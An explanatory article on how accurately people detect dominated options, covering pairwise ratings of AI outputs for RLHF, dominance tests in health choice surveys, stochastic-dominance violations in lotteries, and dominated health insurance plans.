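# How accurately human raters detect dominated options when comparing complex AI outputs

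## What a dominated option is and how rater accuracy is measured

An option is dominated if another available option is at least as good in every relevant respect and better in at least one. Economists and psychologists put dominated options into choice experiments because picking one is a mistake whatever the chooser's tastes. Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants show raters (people who judge AI outputs, mostly for pay) two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train their systems on the judgments. A rater who picks a dominated answer, one with an extra flaw and no compensating merit, adds an error to the training data.

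Direct measurements of that error are scarce. Most experiments on AI outputs use constructed pairs, in which the experimenter intends one output to be worse. Some experimenters plant a single error in a copy of a good output, which comes close to strict dominance. Others only ask for a weaker answer, which may still be better than the other output in some respects. How well a result measures the detection of dominated options depends heavily on which method the experimenter used.

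### Dominance in a product and in a program

Suppose a shopper compares laptops on price, battery life and warranty.

| Laptop | Price (dollars) | Battery (hours) | Warranty (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 12 | 3 |
| B | 700 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 600 | 9 | 2 |

A dominates B because it costs the same, runs longer and has a longer warranty. A does not dominate C, which is 100 dollars cheaper, so someone who works at a desk all day can sensibly buy C. There is no similar reason to buy B when A is available.

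Suppose a shopper scores each laptop by giving positive weights $w_p$ to a dollar saved, $w_b$ to an hour of battery and $w_g$ to a year of warranty, then adding up the results. A's lead over B is $3w_b + w_g$, which is positive for every set of positive weights. A's lead over C is $3w_b + w_g - 100w_p$, which can be positive or negative. A researcher can therefore learn something about the shopper's weights from a choice of C over A, but not from a choice of B over A, which must be due to inattention, misunderstanding or a slip. A also ranks above B under any other way of valuing laptops that rises with each attribute.

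A user asks an AI for a function that returns the average of a list of numbers and gets two outputs. Output A adds the numbers and divides by how many there are. Output B is the same text, comments included, except that it divides by one less than the count. Given 2, 4 and 6, output A returns 4 and output B returns 6. B is as good as A in style, length and explanation but worse in correctness, so A dominates B.

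Dominance is easier to spot in the laptops than in the programs. A shopper can find it by reading down the columns of the table, which makes it transparent dominance. A rater can see which line of the program differs but still has to work out which version is right. This is hidden dominance, which appears only after calculation, rearrangement or checking, and some gambles also have it. How much of an obstacle hidden dominance is depends on verifiability, meaning how easily and conclusively someone can check an output's correctness. The averaging function is highly verifiable because running it on three numbers shows within seconds whether it is correct. A broken line in a climate simulation that needs a week to run makes its program just as inferior but is far easier to miss.

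### From a rater's choice to a trained system

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two outputs for the same prompt and says which is better. A developer uses the stored choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the outputs that raters chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the AI system then produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the system toward outputs that score highly. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts RLHF among the standard tools for aligning model outputs with human judgment, together with direct preference optimization, which trains on the choices without a separate reward model. In both methods, when a rater mistakenly chooses the broken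 program, the data record that B beat A, with nothing to distinguish the mistake from a correct choice.

Reward models commonly learn their scores through a formula that economists also apply to shoppers and patients, the logit choice model, or Bradley–Terry model when there are two options:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(v_A - v_B))}$$

Here $P(A \text{ over } B)$ is the probability that a rater picks A, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the values of the two outputs on a common scale, and $\exp$ is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the values. It is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 98% with a gap of 4.

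*Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) describes the model behind the formula above for surveys that ask people to choose between treatments or services. Each option has a measured value $v$ plus a random term for everything the researcher cannot measure, including slips and private considerations, and the respondent picks the option with the higher total. The formula follows if the random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. The size of the noise also sets the unit in which values are measured, so two raters with identical values but different levels of care have different gaps.

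In this model, the probability of choosing the better output never reaches 100%, so even people who understand the task will sometimes choose a dominated option. Dominance determines the sign of $v_A - v_B$ but not its size. If the one flaw in the worse output matters little to raters, the difference is small and the predicted error rate is close to 50%.

### Where the right answer comes from

Accuracy is the share of judgments that match a reference answer about which output is better or correct. Researchers get reference answers by building a known difference into the outputs, running an objective check, or asking experts to judge. Any mistake in these answers carries over into the accuracy figure.

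An experimenter who constructs a pair knows the correct answer in advance. The averaging programs work this way, as do dominance tests, which are survey questions with a dominated option that researchers include to check whether respondents understand the task and pay attention. The method fails if the pair lacks the intended difference. Tervonen and colleagues obtained the test questions and failure rates from 14 health studies. More than 10% of respondents chose the supposedly dominated option in only one study, and that study's question was flawed because neither option dominated the other. Respondents may also infer attributes that the survey doesn't show. If they take a high cost of care as a sign of good care, for instance, the more expensive of two otherwise identical clinics is no longer inferior.

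When two AI outputs are meant to differ in one way, they often differ in another way too. In the legal pairs that Yang and colleagues made at set quality levels, the output intended to be better was also longer 99.3% of the time, so a rater who chose by length alone would have seemed almost perfectly accurate without judging the legal content.

An objective check, such as running a program or comparing the final number with a known solution, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about quality. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery (2024) converted existing hard datasets in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding into pairs of responses whose labels reflect objective correctness. But objective checks can pass bad outputs or reject good ones. A test that gives the averaging function the list −1, 0, 1 passes both versions, because zero divided by either three or two is zero. A check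 that expects one particular answer can reject other valid answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a multicultural benchmark of riddles, individual language models acting as graders rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers labelled simply correct. Those rates don't estimate the error rate of program tests, but a test written around one expected output can also reject valid alternatives.

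Objective checks are also limited because they usually cover only correctness. If the correct response is less clear than the other, the pair still has a sound reference answer for which response is correct, but the correct response does not strictly dominate the other.

Where no such check exists, researchers rely on human judgment, preferably from specialists, but human labels also contain errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 records on which language models and the original datasets' annotators disagreed. A significant portion of the models' supposed errors were actually annotator errors, and in a few records both the models and the annotators were wrong.

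Better qualifications do not remove the problem on hard items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), five subject specialists with doctorates labelled texts from two earlier studies. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where language models mostly agreed with one another, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. If each of those contested texts has one right label, at least one specialist is wrong in every disagreement, so the specialists' average accuracy there cannot exceed 80%. The specialists were labelling texts rather than comparing two outputs, but there is no obvious reason why experts who judge difficult pairs would avoid the same problem.

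### Accuracy, agreement and chance

Agreement is the share of judgments on which raters match each other, whether or not they are right. Suppose three raters compare the averaging programs from the earlier example. All three vaguely remember from a statistics course that the formula for sample variance divides by one less than the count, so they assume output B's author is competent and pick it. Their agreement is 100%, but their accuracy is 0%.

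Less extreme agreement rates leave accuracy almost as uncertain. Two raters who agree on 80% of pairs disagree on the other 20%, and exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, which contributes 10 percentage points to their average accuracy. On the remaining 80% they may both be right or both be wrong, so their average accuracy can lie anywhere between 10% and 90%. Low agreement therefore limits how high average accuracy can be, but high agreement guarantees very little accuracy. Yang and colleagues warn that raters can agree by converging on surface cues, which are visible features such as length that are only loosely related to quality.

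Guessing gets half of all pairs right, so chance accuracy in a pairwise comparison is 50%. A rater who always picks the output on the left also scores 50%, as long as the experimenter randomises the positions. A rater who spots the flaw in only 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest would score 70%. A score well below 50%, over enough pairs to rule out chance, means that something draws raters toward the worse output.

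Agreement between raters also has to be compared with the level expected by chance, which is not always 50%. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts who reviewed annotations agreed 92.6% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.067. Almost every label was "correct", so experts who assigned that label at the same rate without looking at the annotations would have agreed roughly 92% of the time.

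Measured accuracy depends on how ties are counted. One convention is to count a tie as half a correct judgment, which is what a guess earns on average. Yang and colleagues do this when two outputs receive equal scores. Suppose a rater gets 60 pairs right and 20 wrong and calls 20 ties. The rater's accuracy is 70% with half credit, 75% if ties are dropped, and 60% if they count as misses. For strictly dominated pairs, there is a good case for counting ties as misses, since a rater who declares a tie has either missed the flaw or decided that it does not matter.

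### Items with no single right answer

Measuring rater accuracy requires a right answer, and it is doubtful that one exists for much of what raters judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which a single rater may consider several ratings correct, a problem beyond ordinary disagreement between people. The paper attributes it to missing linguistic or cultural context, which it calls ambiguity, and to an incomplete definition of the property being rated, which it calls vagueness. A rater asked whether a joke is toxic, without knowing who told it to whom or what counts as toxic, may reasonably accept both "yes" and "no".

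Many rating tasks nevertheless require a single answer, which loses information. If 60% of raters choose output A and 40% choose output B, it could be that 60% think A is better and 40% think B is. It could also be that 20% prefer A, while the other 80% find either choice reasonable and split evenly. Guerdan and colleagues prove, within their model of how raters settle such cases, that nobody can recover the underlying pattern from forced choices unless the task offers a separate option for each combination of answers that a rater might accept. For pairwise comparisons, they recommend adding a clearly defined Tie option. Where that is impractical, they recommend having raters mark every answer that could reasonably apply, which they call a response set.

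Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating automated judges against forced-choice ratings could select one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge their own method selected. The comparison is partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what those people would have accepted. The 31% is best read as an indication of how large the distortion can get. None of the 11 tasks tested strict dominance.

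This objection mostly does not apply to strict dominance. Raters may have no settled view on how much correctness should count against clarity, but when two programs are equally clear, the correct one is better under every weighting, so a vague standard of "better" does no harm. Ambiguity about context can still cause problems. A teacher who wants a debugging exercise has a use for the broken averaging function, and a rater who imagines that teacher has not made a mistake. Stating the purpose in the prompt removes most of this ambiguity.

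An output built to be worse can still be better in some way. A language model asked for a less thorough answer will probably also write a shorter one, which a reader in a hurry may like. If 30% of raters choose the "worse" output, they include both people who missed its weaknesses and people who noticed them but preferred the brevity, and forced choices alone cannot separate the two groups. When an experimenter plants an error by changing only one line, the two copies are otherwise identical, so any mistakes in the original affect both equally. But if the experimenter also rewrites the surrounding paragraph so that the error reads smoothly, the faulty copy may end up better written, and a rater could choose it for that reason.

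## Dominated options in surveys that list every attribute

Survey researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity because they write both options and reduce each to a short list of facts. In a discrete choice experiment, they describe hypothetical treatments, jobs or services by a fixed set of attributes, vary the level of each attribute, and ask people to choose between the options, usually around ten times. They then use the choices to estimate how much weight people give to each attribute.

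Hazlewood, Pokharel and colleagues (2020), in *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn’s disease*, asked 155 patients with this chronic bowel disease 13 questions, each presenting three treatments. Six attributes described every treatment, including the chance of remission, the chance of a side effect that forces patients to stop treatment, and how the drug is taken. The choices implied that patients would, on average, accept a small risk of serious infection and a possible increase in cancer risk for a 14-point rise in the chance of remission.

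Questions about preferences have no wrong answer, so researchers often add a dominance test, a question that does have one. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening*, for example, asked each participant eight ordinary questions and one with a dominated option. Such tests involve strict dominance on the listed attributes, provided that respondents rank the levels of each attribute as the researchers expect.

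### A dominance test as the respondent sees it

In *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences*, Wright, Vass and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people in the UK aged 18 to 45 to choose between programmes that screen newborns' blood for nine serious conditions. Each respondent answered seven questions, one of which was a dominance test, and could choose no screening in any of them. The pair below is an illustration made from the study's attributes and levels.

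| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment available | Stops the disease from getting worse | Relieves some of the symptoms |
| Time to diagnosis and start of treatment | 3 days | 21 days |
| Is the blood sample stored? | Yes | Yes |
| Chance that a positive result is wrong | 1% | 5% |

Programme 1 is better in three rows and equal in the fourth. The storage row has to be equal because parents can reasonably disagree about whether a laboratory should keep their baby's blood. A respondent can see which programme is better by reading the four rows, without arithmetic or medical knowledge. Even so, 17.6% of respondents failed the study's own dominance test.

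### How often people choose the dominated option

In the broadest count, Tervonen and colleagues reviewed 112 health-related choice experiments published in 2015 and found that only 28 included a dominance test. The most common reason researchers gave for adding one was concern about whether respondents understood the task (eight studies), followed by concern about attention (four) and an interest in testing rationality (three).

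Across the 24 experiments for which the review lists rates, the share of respondents who chose the dominated option ranged from 0% to 21%, with a median of about 4%. All but two rates were below 10%. The 21% came from the one question that had no dominated option, so the highest rate on a valid test was 10%. Many of the published papers left out details of their tests, and only half of the researchers whom Tervonen and colleagues contacted supplied them. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because researchers with embarrassing results had the least reason to reply.

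Individual studies vary more widely. Hazlewood and colleagues put two dominance tests at the start of their survey as warm-up questions, and none of the 155 patients failed either one. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2%.

Farooqui, Tan and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults*, found a much higher rate in Singapore. Interviewers visited 1,000 people aged 50 and over at home and showed them pairs of walking programmes that differed in travel time, fees, cash rewards and other attributes. In the dominance test, 19.8% picked the programme that was worse in at least one respect and better in none.

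The highest rate of dominated choices comes from a survey of 626 heart failure patients in the United States, which Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026) analysed in *Guidance or Misdirection?*. Patients chose between two implantable devices and a "No Device" option. In one training question, both devices added a risk of death or complications and offered no benefit, but 54% of the patients still chose a device.

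Genie and colleagues say that 10–20% of people usually choose dominated options, citing earlier work that includes *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* (Johnson, Yang and Reed, 2019). That range fits the surveys in Singapore and the UK but is well above most of the rates that Tervonen and colleagues collected. Johnson and colleagues studied a wider set of problems than dominated options. They gave other researchers a program that runs up to six checks on survey data, and 21 researchers sent back results from 55 data sets. The most common check was for "attribute dominance", which means always choosing whichever option is best on one particular attribute and is a different problem from choosing a dominated option. The most frequent failures were on stability, which researchers usually test by repeating a question to see whether the answer changes. A failure rate for internal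 validity in general therefore can't be used as the rate at which people choose dominated options.

Each survey used a different dominance test, and some dominated options are much worse than others, so we can't conclude from these studies that Crohn's disease patients are more careful than older Singaporeans.

### How many failures to expect

When option A dominates option B, the failure rate is the chance of choosing B. Under the logit choice model, this is predicted to be $1/(1+\exp(v_A - v_B))$, where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the options' values. If the values differ by 1, the predicted failure rate is about $1/(1+2.72)$, or 27%. If they differ by 3, it is about $1/(1+20.1)$, or 5%.

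The screening programmes in the table show how such a gap arises. In one of the models that Wright and colleagues fitted, stopping the disease is worth 0.687 more than relieving symptoms. Each day of waiting lowers a programme's value by 0.021, so the 18-day difference adds 0.378 to the gap. Each percentage point of false positives up to 5% lowers it by 0.137, so the four-point difference adds 0.548. With a total gap of 1.61, the model predicts that 17% of people choosing between the two programmes would pick the worse one. If the programmes differed only in waiting time, at 3 days against 7, the gap would be 0.084 and the predicted failure rate 48%. Both versions are equally easy to read, and choosing the dominated programme is equally indefensible in both, but in the second people have very little reason to care which programme they get.

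The choice of test question can therefore greatly change the failure rate, even within one survey. For a survey on end-of-life care, Tervonen and colleagues predicted a failure rate of anywhere from 0.5% to 49.8%, depending on which dominated pair was used. The pair actually used had a predicted rate of 6.8%, and 3.7% of respondents failed.

A small difference between the options may also have contributed to the high failure rate in Singapore. Among respondents who passed the test, Farooqui and colleagues found no significant difference in preference between free travel and a fare of two or five dollars, or between enrolment fees of 20 and 50 dollars. If the two programmes in the dominance test differed mainly on those attributes, many failures would be unsurprising.

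Tervonen and colleagues made this kind of prediction for 15 choice sets and compared it with the actual failure rate for the 14 that had one. Respondents failed significantly less often than predicted in seven sets, about as often as predicted in five, and significantly more often in two. Half of these comparisons are shown here.

| Subject of the survey | Respondents | Observed failures | Predicted failures | Result |
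|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing before an epilepsy drug | 82 | 6.1% | 49.4% | Fewer than predicted |
| Allocation of health care resources | 656 | 5.0% | 36.6% | Fewer than predicted |
| Diabetes drugs | 245 | 4.3% | 25.8% | Fewer than predicted |
| End-of-life care | 542 | 3.7% | 6.8% | Fewer than predicted |
| Priorities in genetic testing | 608 | 2.3% | 1.4% | No significant difference |
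| Breast cancer treatment | 155 | 5.8% | 3.1% | More than predicted |
| Meningococcal B vaccine | 449 | 0.7% | 0.1% at most | More than predicted |

Neither excess is large. In the vaccine survey, three people failed where the model predicted fewer than one. In the breast cancer survey, nine failed where it predicted about five, and the test statistic of 1.97 barely passed the usual cutoff of 1.96. These comparisons don't suggest that people are unusually bad at recognising dominated options. If anything, people do better on them than we would expect from their other answers.

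That comparison is a weak test, though, because the prediction was easy to beat. The epilepsy survey had only 82 respondents and very imprecise estimates, so its model predicted little better than a coin toss on any question.

Differences in taste also inflate the predicted failure rates. If half of the respondents care mainly about waiting times and the other half about false positives, a model that gives everyone the same weights treats much of their disagreement as noise. This disagreement shouldn't matter in a dominance test, because everyone has a reason to choose the same option. Wright and colleagues also fitted a model that lets the weights vary between people. Using its average weights for respondents who had read a leaflet about screening increases the gap between the two programmes in the illustration from 1.61 to 2.57 and lowers the predicted failure rate from 17% to 7%. For their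 actual test question, Wright and colleagues used a model with one set of weights for everyone, which predicted that 30% would fail. They took the lower observed rate of 17.6% as a sign of good data, but a model that allowed for differences in taste might have predicted a rate closer to 17.6%, or even below it.

The prediction also depends on how carefully people answered the rest of the survey. If most respondents ticked boxes at random, the fitted weights would shrink toward zero and the predicted failure rate would rise toward 50%, so even a high failure rate would look normal. A failure rate in line with the prediction therefore shows only that people answered the dominance test about as erratically as the other questions. This noise can include a good deal of carelessness.

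### Why people choose the worse option

Inattention is the most obvious explanation. Someone who picks at random between two options passes half the time, so if everyone else passed, a 4% failure rate would mean that 8% of respondents were guessing. The same calculation gives about 40% for Singapore, which is hard to believe of people sitting at home with an interviewer. For the UK survey, it gives about 35% if respondents ignored the option of no screening, which is easier to believe because those who received the written information spent a median of 52 seconds on it.

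Guessing does not explain the results of the heart failure survey. Two of the three options were dominated devices, so a patient who guessed would choose a dominated device two-thirds of the time, and 81% of the patients would have had to guess for 54% to choose one, as they did. But the patients who failed went on to make sensible choices overall. Genie and colleagues found that these patients favoured devices that improved daily functioning and avoided those with higher risks of death or complications.

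Misunderstanding is a more likely explanation for some of these patients' choices. Before the main survey, the researchers tested the question in interviews with six people. Three chose a device but, when asked about it, said they had made a mistake and would switch to no device. In the main survey, half of the patients who failed saw a follow-up screen, which stated that the device offered no improvement in daily activities and carried a risk of death or complications. They could then answer again. Of these 170 patients, 71% still chose a device. A simple misreading does not easily explain this, although some patients may have misunderstood the correction too.

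Genie and colleagues suggest that many patients saw value in the devices beyond what the table listed. A patient may assume that doctors would not offer a useless implant, or may prefer doing something to doing nothing. In the fitted model, the labels "Device A" and "Device B" scored 0.45 and 0.54 higher than "No Device", regardless of the listed attributes. If the listed attributes were equal, people choosing between one device and no device would therefore pick the device about 60% of the time. The researchers never asked patients for their reasons, so the belief in unlisted value is inferred from their choices. A patient who believes in an unlisted benefit may be wrong about the facts but has not knowingly chosen a worse option.

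Simplifying rules are a weak explanation for failed dominance tests. Someone who compares the screening programmes in the illustration above only by their false-positive rates ignores half the table but still picks the right one, because a dominating option is never worse on any attribute. Such a rule can cause a failure only when the two options are equal on the one attribute the person looks at, and the person has to guess. In the Crohn's disease survey, 15 patients always chose the treatment that was best on one attribute. None of them failed a dominance test, because one treatment in each test was better on every attribute.

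In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) gave 201 people 12 ordinary choice questions and two constructed validity tests, and asked those who failed about their choices. Of the 34 people who failed, 38–42% gave reasons other than ignoring attributes or using a simplifying rule. MacDonald and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a "failure" as an unexpected answer that deserves further inquiry. The common practice of excluding people who fail therefore removes some who were paying attention.

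However, this evidence comes from only 34 people, so the 40% share could easily be a quarter or more than half in a larger sample. People who ticked the wrong box may also invent a reason when asked, to avoid seeming careless. And the results cover validity tests in general, not only dominance tests, so they don't show how many people choose a strictly dominated option on purpose. Still, these results and the heart failure survey both suggest that inattention may not explain every failure.

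### When nobody lists the differences

In all of these surveys, the researchers did the hardest part of the comparison by deciding which attributes mattered, measuring each option on them and printing the results side by side. A rater comparing two long chatbot answers gets no such table. If one answer gives a wrong drug dose in its sixth paragraph, the rater has to notice that the doses differ and work out which is right before using that difference to choose between the answers.

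Let $d$ be the chance that a rater detects the flaw and $c$ the chance of choosing correctly after detecting it. If the rater guesses whenever the flaw goes unnoticed, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = d \times c + (1-d) \times 0.5$$

In a survey's dominance test, $d$ is close to 1 for anyone who reads the table, so the failure rate mostly measures how far $c$ falls short of 1. If $c$ is 96%, in line with the median failure rate of about 4%, a rater who detects 40% of flaws is right 68% of the time. Raising $c$ to 100% would increase that to only 70%. Nearly all of this rater's errors come from missed flaws, and a survey that lists every attribute can't measure how often raters miss them.

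## Dominated options whose inferiority must be worked out

People can miss the worse option even when they have all the facts they need, because in some choices they can identify it only by rearranging or adding up the figures, and many people don't do this. Psychologists have studied this hidden dominance with lotteries in which one option strictly dominates the other. Economists have studied it with the health insurance plans that American employers offer, where one plan dominates another financially, although the more expensive plan may have a small advantage, such as spreading costs over the year.

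### Two lotteries with twenty tickets each

In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) asked people to choose between two lotteries. A randomly selected participant would win the amount on a ticket drawn from the lottery they had chosen.

| Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|
| 18 tickets win £96 | 17 tickets win £96 |
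| 1 ticket wins £14 | 1 ticket wins £90 |
| 1 ticket wins £12 | 2 tickets win £12 |

Most people choose B, which is the worse lottery. You can check that B is worse by counting how many tickets in each lottery pay at least a given amount.

| Prize of at least | Tickets in A | Tickets in B |
|---|---|---|
| £12 | 20 | 20 |
| £14 | 19 | 18 |
| £90 | 18 | 18 |
| £96 | 18 | 17 |

A is at least as good as B in every row and better in two. A therefore has first-order stochastic dominance over B, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a higher chance for some amounts. Someone who prefers more money to less has no reason to choose B, whatever their attitude to risk.

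The dominance becomes transparent when the tickets of both lotteries are in matching groups, which psychologists call the split form.

| Tickets | Prize in A | Prize in B |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | £96 | £96 |
| 1 | £96 | £90 |
| 1 | £14 | £12 |
| 1 | £12 | £12 |

The tickets are the same as before, but A's £96 tickets and B's £12 tickets are now each split across two lines, so a reader can see that A is equal or better in every row.

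Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues recruited 1,309 people online and analysed the answers of 1,072, after removing duplicate internet addresses and the fastest and slowest responses. In the compact form, 68% chose B. The rate was 71% for a second pair, built in the same way with 25 tickets. In a separate group that saw the first pair in split form, 18% chose B.

Guessing would produce an error rate of about 50%, so something in the compact display must draw people toward B. The small difference in value between the tickets doesn't explain the result either. A ticket in A is worth £87.70 on average and a ticket in B £87.30. With a 40p gap, the logit choice model would predict nearly as many wrong choices as right ones, but it never predicts more. The gap is also 40p in the split form, where most people choose correctly. It may help to explain why 18% still chose wrongly there, well above the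 median failure rate of about 4% in the health surveys' dominance tests.

### Why the worse lottery looks better

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum devised the method for constructing such pairs, which he explains in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory* (2004). It starts from a simpler lottery, here one with 18 tickets for £96 and two for £12. Raising one of the £12 prizes to £14 improves the lottery and gives A, while lowering one of the £96 prizes to £90 makes it worse and gives B. But the first change adds another line with a small prize to A's description, and the second adds another line with a large prize to B's.

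Suppose a reader simply averages the prizes listed for each option and ignores the number of tickets. The three prizes for A average about £41 and those for B average £66, so B looks much better. In the split form, the averages are £54.50 for A and £52.50 for B, so the reader correctly prefers A without having reasoned any better.

In Birnbaum's own model, people do take account of the number of tickets, but when one line is split into two, the two together get more weight than the original line did. With settings estimated from earlier experiments, the model gives A a value of 45.8 and B 63.1 in the compact form, and A 53.1 and B 51.4 in the split form. Birnbaum published the prediction before anyone had tested it, and about 70% of 100 undergraduates then chose the dominated gamble. This makes the explanation more credible than one devised to fit the results.

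Displaying the chances more vividly does not solve the problem. In four studies with 3,440 participants, Birnbaum described the chances in words, as pie charts, as numbers of tickets and as lists of every ticket's prize. In all 12 combinations of format and labelling, the majority chose the dominated gamble in compact form and the dominating one in split form. This happened even with pie charts, where a careful viewer could match the slices of one chart to those of the other.

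The display can affect people's preferences even when the two options are identical. In a second experiment, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues asked 401 people to compare lottery A in compact form with the same lottery in split form, and let them say that they were indifferent. Only 33% said so, while 53% preferred the split version, which has an extra line for a £96 prize.

### Training people to see the dominance

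Since the split form helps so much, teaching people to split the lotteries themselves seems reasonable. Some members of the team expected this to work well, but Birnbaum had suspected that effective training might take a graduate-level course.

In the first experiment, participants chose between two compact lotteries, then went through a training animation in which they had to switch between the compact and split views at least six times. Lines on the screen marked where each group of tickets divided. They were told to compare the lotteries ticket by ticket and look for the one that always paid at least as much. Then they chose again between compact lotteries. Of the 687 people in the training, 166 switched from the dominated lottery to the dominating one and 92 switched the other way, a net improvement of 11 percentage points.

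Participants also chose between the lotteries during training, when the split view was available. Among those who trained on lotteries A and B, 243 chose A, the better lottery. When the same two lotteries came back in compact form, 110 of the 243 chose B. Many people could evidently recognise the better lottery when the display split the lotteries for them, but did not split them themselves when shown only the compact form. Participants who switched views more often during training made slightly fewer errors afterwards, though this may only be because careful people switched more.

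The second experiment, with 1,998 people, tested several other explanations for the small effect, including that people improve merely by seeing the lotteries twice. In a control group that waited 20 seconds instead of training, the share choosing B, the worse lottery, barely changed, from 65% to 66%. In the matching group that trained, it fell from 70% to 59%, so the training worked, but most people still chose B.

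Commitment to an earlier answer did not explain the errors either, because 56% of another group, who trained before making any choice, chose B. The errors also did not come from forcing indifferent people to pick an option. When 401 participants could say they were indifferent, only 17 did so before the training.

Careless slips also played a limited role. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues gave participants the same choices more than once and used the reversals to separate slips from stable preferences. They estimated that slips affected roughly one choice in seven, and that 72% of the control group and 63% of the trained group had a stable preference for B over A.

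To test whether some people prefer B even though they know it is worse, the researchers asked 395 participants which lottery they preferred and which was more likely to yield a better outcome. Before training, 305 preferred B, and 294 of them also said that B was more likely to yield the better outcome, so very few showed any sign of knowing that they had chosen the worse lottery. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about half of the participants got the second question wrong for another pair, in which neither lottery dominated. They may have taken the question to mean "which is better overall?" and just repeated their preference.

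People with more education choose dominated gambles less often, but many still choose them. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues cite earlier figures from Birnbaum in which about 70% of high school graduates, 60% of people with bachelor's degrees and 50% of people with PhDs chose the dominated gamble. Among PhDs who had read an article or book on decision making, the rate was 42%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. These groups differ in more than their schooling, so the figures don't show what effect a degree would have on any one person.

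### When the safer gamble is the worse one

Some people reject the better gamble even when they don't need to rearrange the outcomes to see that it is better. Birnbaum had undergraduates choose between gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a marble was red, white or blue, each equally likely. In one question, the first gamble paid $10, $9 or $8 depending on the colour, and the second always paid $8. The first transparently dominates the second because it never pays less and pays more for two of the three colours, yet a quarter of the choices went to the certain $8.

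That figure comes from 220 students who answered the other questions consistently, so it is not due to students clicking at random throughout. Each student answered each question twice, which again made it possible to estimate how much of the error was stable. Across four such tests, the estimated share of students who truly preferred the dominated gamble ranged from 4% to 18%.

In ordinary questions, where neither gamble dominated, most of these students usually chose the safer gamble, the one with the smaller spread of prizes. Of all 220 students, 89 had this preference. In the two dominance tests where the safer gamble was the worse one, an estimated 45% and 28% of these 89 preferred it. In the two tests where it was the better one, only 12% and 6% chose wrongly. Among the other 131 students, the error rate was about 3% on all four tests.

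The likely reason is that nearly every other question in the experiment set a safe gamble against a riskier one that paid more on average. A student who disliked risk could answer these questions by choosing the safe gamble, without comparing the prizes colour by colour. This is a conjecture, since nobody asked the students how they chose. But a rule of choosing the gamble whose prizes vary less could lead to the dominated option, because those prizes can also be lower for every colour. In the health surveys, a rule that looks at a single attribute could hardly produce such failures.

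### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) found the same kind of error in decisions with real money at stake. They examined the health plans that 23,894 employees of an American firm chose from a menu of plans that differed only financially. The financial terms included a premium, which employees pay whether or not they fall ill, and a deductible, the amount of medical bills they must pay each year before the insurer starts to contribute.

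In one comparison, an employee could pay $528 more in premiums to get a deductible that was $250 lower, for example $750 instead of $1,000.

| Medical bills in the year | Most that the lower deductible can save | Extra premium | Smallest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $528 | $528 |
| $900 | $150 | $528 | $378 |
| $20,000 | $250 | $528 | $278 |

The plan with the lower deductible costs every employee at least $278 more, so choosing between the plans doesn't require the usual guess about one's future health. Employees only need to subtract $250 from $528, but they have to realise that these are the numbers to compare.

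Of the 23,894 employees, 61% chose a plan that was dominated in this way. Taxes explain a small part of that figure. American employees often pay premiums from untaxed income and deductibles from taxed income, so a dollar of premium costs them less than a dollar of medical bills. After adjusting for tax, Bhargava and colleagues still found that 55% had chosen a dominated plan. In the example above, the after-tax cost of the extra premium would equal the largest possible saving only if the tax rate were about 53%.

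Other firms offer similar menus. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that at roughly half of the firms they studied, the high-deductible plan financially dominates the low-deductible one across a wide range of medical spending. The expected saving is typically over $500 a year, often with no increase in financial risk.

*Suboptimal Decision Making in Health Plan Choices*, by Brooks and Hamman, examined whether people at a second employer corrected the mistake over time. It followed about 1,300 employees at one site of a large public organisation for four years. In the second year, the employer raised its yearly payment into the savings account that came with the high-deductible plan, from $170 to $750 for a single employee, and changed the terms of the other plans. From then on, the high-deductible plan was cheaper however ill the employee became,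 saving single people about $150 to $1,400 a year. By the fourth year, under 20% of employees had chosen a dominant plan.

The effort of switching plans was not the main reason employees chose dominated plans. When one insurer left, its customers had to choose a new plan. They spent more time on the decision and consulted more sources than other employees, but 70% still enrolled in a dominated plan. The employer also introduced an interactive tool that recommended the high-deductible plan to everyone. Only 34% of employees used it, and 78% of those who did still enrolled in a dominated plan.

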